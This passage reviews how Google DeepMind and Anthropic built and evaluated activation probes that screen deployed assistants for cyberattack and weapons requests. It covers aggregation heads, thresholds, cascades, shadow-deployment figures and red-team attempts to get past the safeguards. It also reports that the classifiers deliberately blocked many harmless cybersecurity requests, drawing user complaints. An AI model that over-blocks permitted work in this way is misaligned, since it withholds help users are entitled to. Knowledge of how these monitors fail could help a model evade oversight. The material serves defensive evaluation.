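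About half the test comments were toxic, so the experiment would be weak evidence about rare harms even if its figures were consistent. It also doesn't test retraining a head alone, because the updates changed small parts of the encoder too. Selecting the toxic comments that a model misses requires labels in advance. OpenAI's method instead chooses which messages people should label, and labeling is the larger burden when one message in several thousand is harmful.

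## Evidence from probes in deployed AI assistants

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop the AI assistants Gemini and Claude respectively, each published a description of probes they had built for live use. Both companies tested their probes under conditions that most research on harmful requests leaves out, including prompts as long as several books and large samples of ordinary traffic.

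### Gemini probes trained on short prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because they can closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. The probes' features are activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stay fixed.

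The listed training set is small, with 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 conversations that become malicious over several turns. The tests used other kinds of input. Their ordinary short prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Their long prompts combined a request with the contents of several code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The tests also included harmless conversations about security. The main probes had no long prompts in their training or threshold-setting data, because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

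The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. A single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, a point of false positives would cover about 1,000 times as many messages as a point of missed attacks, so one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

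### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

A probe can score every token and then combine the scores into one number for the prompt. The simplest method is to average them. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score +5 each, while the other 9,980 score −1:

average = (20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

A harmless prompt would score −1, so the request barely changes the result. In a 40-token prompt, the same 20 harmful tokens, with the same scores, would bring the average to +2. A head that averages token scores can therefore detect a harmful request in a short prompt but miss the same request in a long one.

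An attention head uses a weighted average instead:

score = Σ e^(a_j) v_j / Σ e^(a_j)

Here v_j is the harm score of token j, and a_j is a second learned score that sets how much the token counts. This weighting helps, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token has 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens make up 93% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, 10% in a 10,000-token prompt, and 0.1% in a million-token prompt.

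Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, since the highest score in the example is 5 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

As a compromise, a rolling-window head computes the weighted average score within every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. With equal weights, a single accidental +5 among nine tokens at −1 averages only −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row at +5 still average 5.

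The table compares these heads with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request. Google's version of the maximum head takes the highest value of each of several learned scores and adds them. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | False positives: ordinary short prompts | ordinary long prompts | harmless security conversations | Missed attacks: short | long | over several turns |
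|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| Rolling windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

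Averaging missed nearly every attack in long prompts, while rolling windows missed 3.0% of them with few false alarms. This is close to the result of training on long prompts, but doesn't require that extra training.

Every probe used the same encoder, so the improvement must come from how the head uses the features. In the clearest comparison, the researchers trained heads with attention but replaced the attention average with a maximum when classifying. The miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.9% to zero, while the false positive rate on ordinary long prompts rose from zero to 44.0%. The frozen features therefore contained a signal of the attack, which the attention average had diluted. Earlier tests for this kind of failure required fitting a new head on labelled data from the new distribution, but this comparison found the signal by changing only the formula used to classify.

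The linear probe may be an unfairly weak baseline. On public datasets, linear probes trained with the same setup had a median ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues think this is because they tuned the setup for larger heads. But poor training of the linear probe can't fully explain the missed attacks in long prompts, because the attention head also missed most of them.

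### Conversations that turn harmful

The new heads helped less with attacks spread over several turns. Rolling windows missed 26.3% of them, about three times the rate for short attacks. The training set had only 41 such conversations, which could be part of the reason. Another linear head, which takes the highest value of a running average, missed 5.4% of these attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations.

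Differences between the heads' false positive rates may be partly due to chance. The rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the attention head's 3.3% and the rolling-window head's 11.5% correspond to two and seven false alarms.

The threshold also makes a large difference. The researchers first set it using a weight of 1 for missed attacks. The rolling-window head then had a false positive rate of only 0.2% on ordinary short prompts and 0.4% on long ones, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, 10.0% of long ones and 39.4% of those spread over several turns. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the probes missed so many attacks.

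Over all the tests, including some not in the table, the reported weighted error is 2.64% for rolling windows, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The paper's text claims that one variant of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but the results list it at 2.50%, worse than Flash. The weighted errors are also uncertain, because applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives about 4.2% for rolling windows and 3.1% for Flash. The order stays the same, but the separate error rates are a safer guide than the weighted ones.

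Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 head designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best head had an error of 2.53%, and both designs they tested from the search used a maximum over tokens. AlphaEvolve's scoring included some long prompts, so the best head had an advantage over those developed with only short prompts.

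### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a slower classifier for the rest. In Google's version, the probe has two thresholds. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper threshold as harmful, and it sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The reported cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. This can happen because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, and the cascade uses the probe's answer only when the probe's score is far from the middle.

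Running the probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. The paper says a cascade costs roughly one-fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. That doesn't fit easily with the 8% figure, which would mean about one-twelfth if every prompt cost the same. An appendix says the cascade sends about 3% of cases to Flash, which would mean about one-thirty-third, though any of these would be a large saving.

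The evidence that the cascade is also more accurate is weaker. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking of the methods. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The probe's interval reflects how much the result would vary with another 100 starts, but not the uncertainty from a limited test set. The researchers also compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data.

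### Claude probes and separately fine-tuned classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the same job. Both are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with.

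The probe joins the activations from every layer into one vector. It scores each token as Claude writes its reply, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens to reduce the effect of isolated high scores. In deployment, they use a running average instead because it takes less memory.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving the beginning a low score. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each position t by

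w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score there. If a harmful exchange has scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, the last one gets 99.7% of the weight, so the low scores at the beginning cost almost nothing. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the mistaken 4 gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

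Such a probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Running a separate model, even one with only 4 billion weights, takes about 8 billion operations per token.

Every classifier's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain harmful information, excluding anyone whose exchanges appeared in the training data. The probe did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the probe. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

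This is a strong result for a linear head on frozen features, but it doesn't compare freezing and fine-tuning the same encoder, because the probe used Claude Sonnet 4's features while the fine-tuned classifiers were smaller models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, suggests that changing part of the encoder can help a good deal. Linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while fine-tuning the protected model's final layer beat a separate classifier 25% of that model's size.

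More labels probably wouldn't close this gap. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more didn't improve it. The limit therefore seems to be the features or what a linear head can do with them, at least for exchanges like those in the training data.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, even though they were all set to refuse general conversations at the same rate. Legitimate scientific questions are closer to the harmful ones than general conversations are.

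### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the detectors ranked the same harmful attempts. The two fine-tuned classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the larger classifier's. They take this as a sign that the probe's errors are more independent.

Averaging two detectors helps more when their errors are independent, because when one gives an unusually low score, the other is less likely to give a low score too. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful messages score 4 points higher on average than harmless ones. The thresholds allow 0.1% false positives, and the correlation between the detectors' scores is the same for both kinds of message.

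| Detector | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|
| One detector | 18% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.8 | 13% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.2 | 2% |

The two detectors are equally accurate in every row. When their scores are less correlated, averaging cancels out more of the random variation, so the averaged scores separate the two kinds of message better.

In Anthropic's tests, the probe combined with the larger fine-tuned classifier did much better than either alone. This combination also did better than the two fine-tuned classifiers together, although that pair takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

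### Results from live traffic

Anthropic's production system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Unlike Google's cascade, Anthropic's system never refuses on the probe's score alone, so the threshold can be low. However, any harmful exchange that scores below the threshold gets through, because the classifier never scores it.

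From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-eighth of the computation of an earlier cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% more computation.

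Anthropic compares the probe system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its first published system. However, its reimplementation of that earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two later systems without probes refused less than the probe system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The periods and models differed, so small differences may not mean much. The probe's clearest benefit was lower compute use, and these figures don't show that it reduced refusals.

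It's also unclear how many of the flags were correct. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. At that rate, the system flags 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If 10 of the 100,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 20% of the flags would be correct. If only one were harmful, the figure would be 2%. Neither company discloses the rate of harmful requests in its traffic or how many of those requests go undetected.

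The developers assessed their own systems, and outsiders can't repeat the main tests because much of the data is private. Google's report also gives no accuracy figures from live use. It includes tests on public datasets with an open model, but the training and test examples came from the same distributions, so these tests don't check the results on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop determined adversaries who adapt to the probes. Anthropic reports better results for its production system. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found only one method that worked on most of their target questions.

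A good offline score doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a monitor with a ROC-AUC of 0.998 had not necessarily identified malicious content. It also cites a case in which acting on the output of a model with a ROC-AUC of 0.94 could make an agent succeed less often.

### Safeguards on later Claude models

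Anthropic continued to use probes later in 2026. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that probes monitored three categories of use. Anthropic also gave only vetted partners access to the model, so the probes were not the only protection.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it deliberately set the safety classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and allowed many more such blocks than in any earlier launch. In describing the cyber safeguards, Anthropic doesn't say whether they include probes. It says it still blocks a large fraction of cybersecurity requests that it considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. It says a later update to the biology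 classifier made it block far fewer harmless requests.
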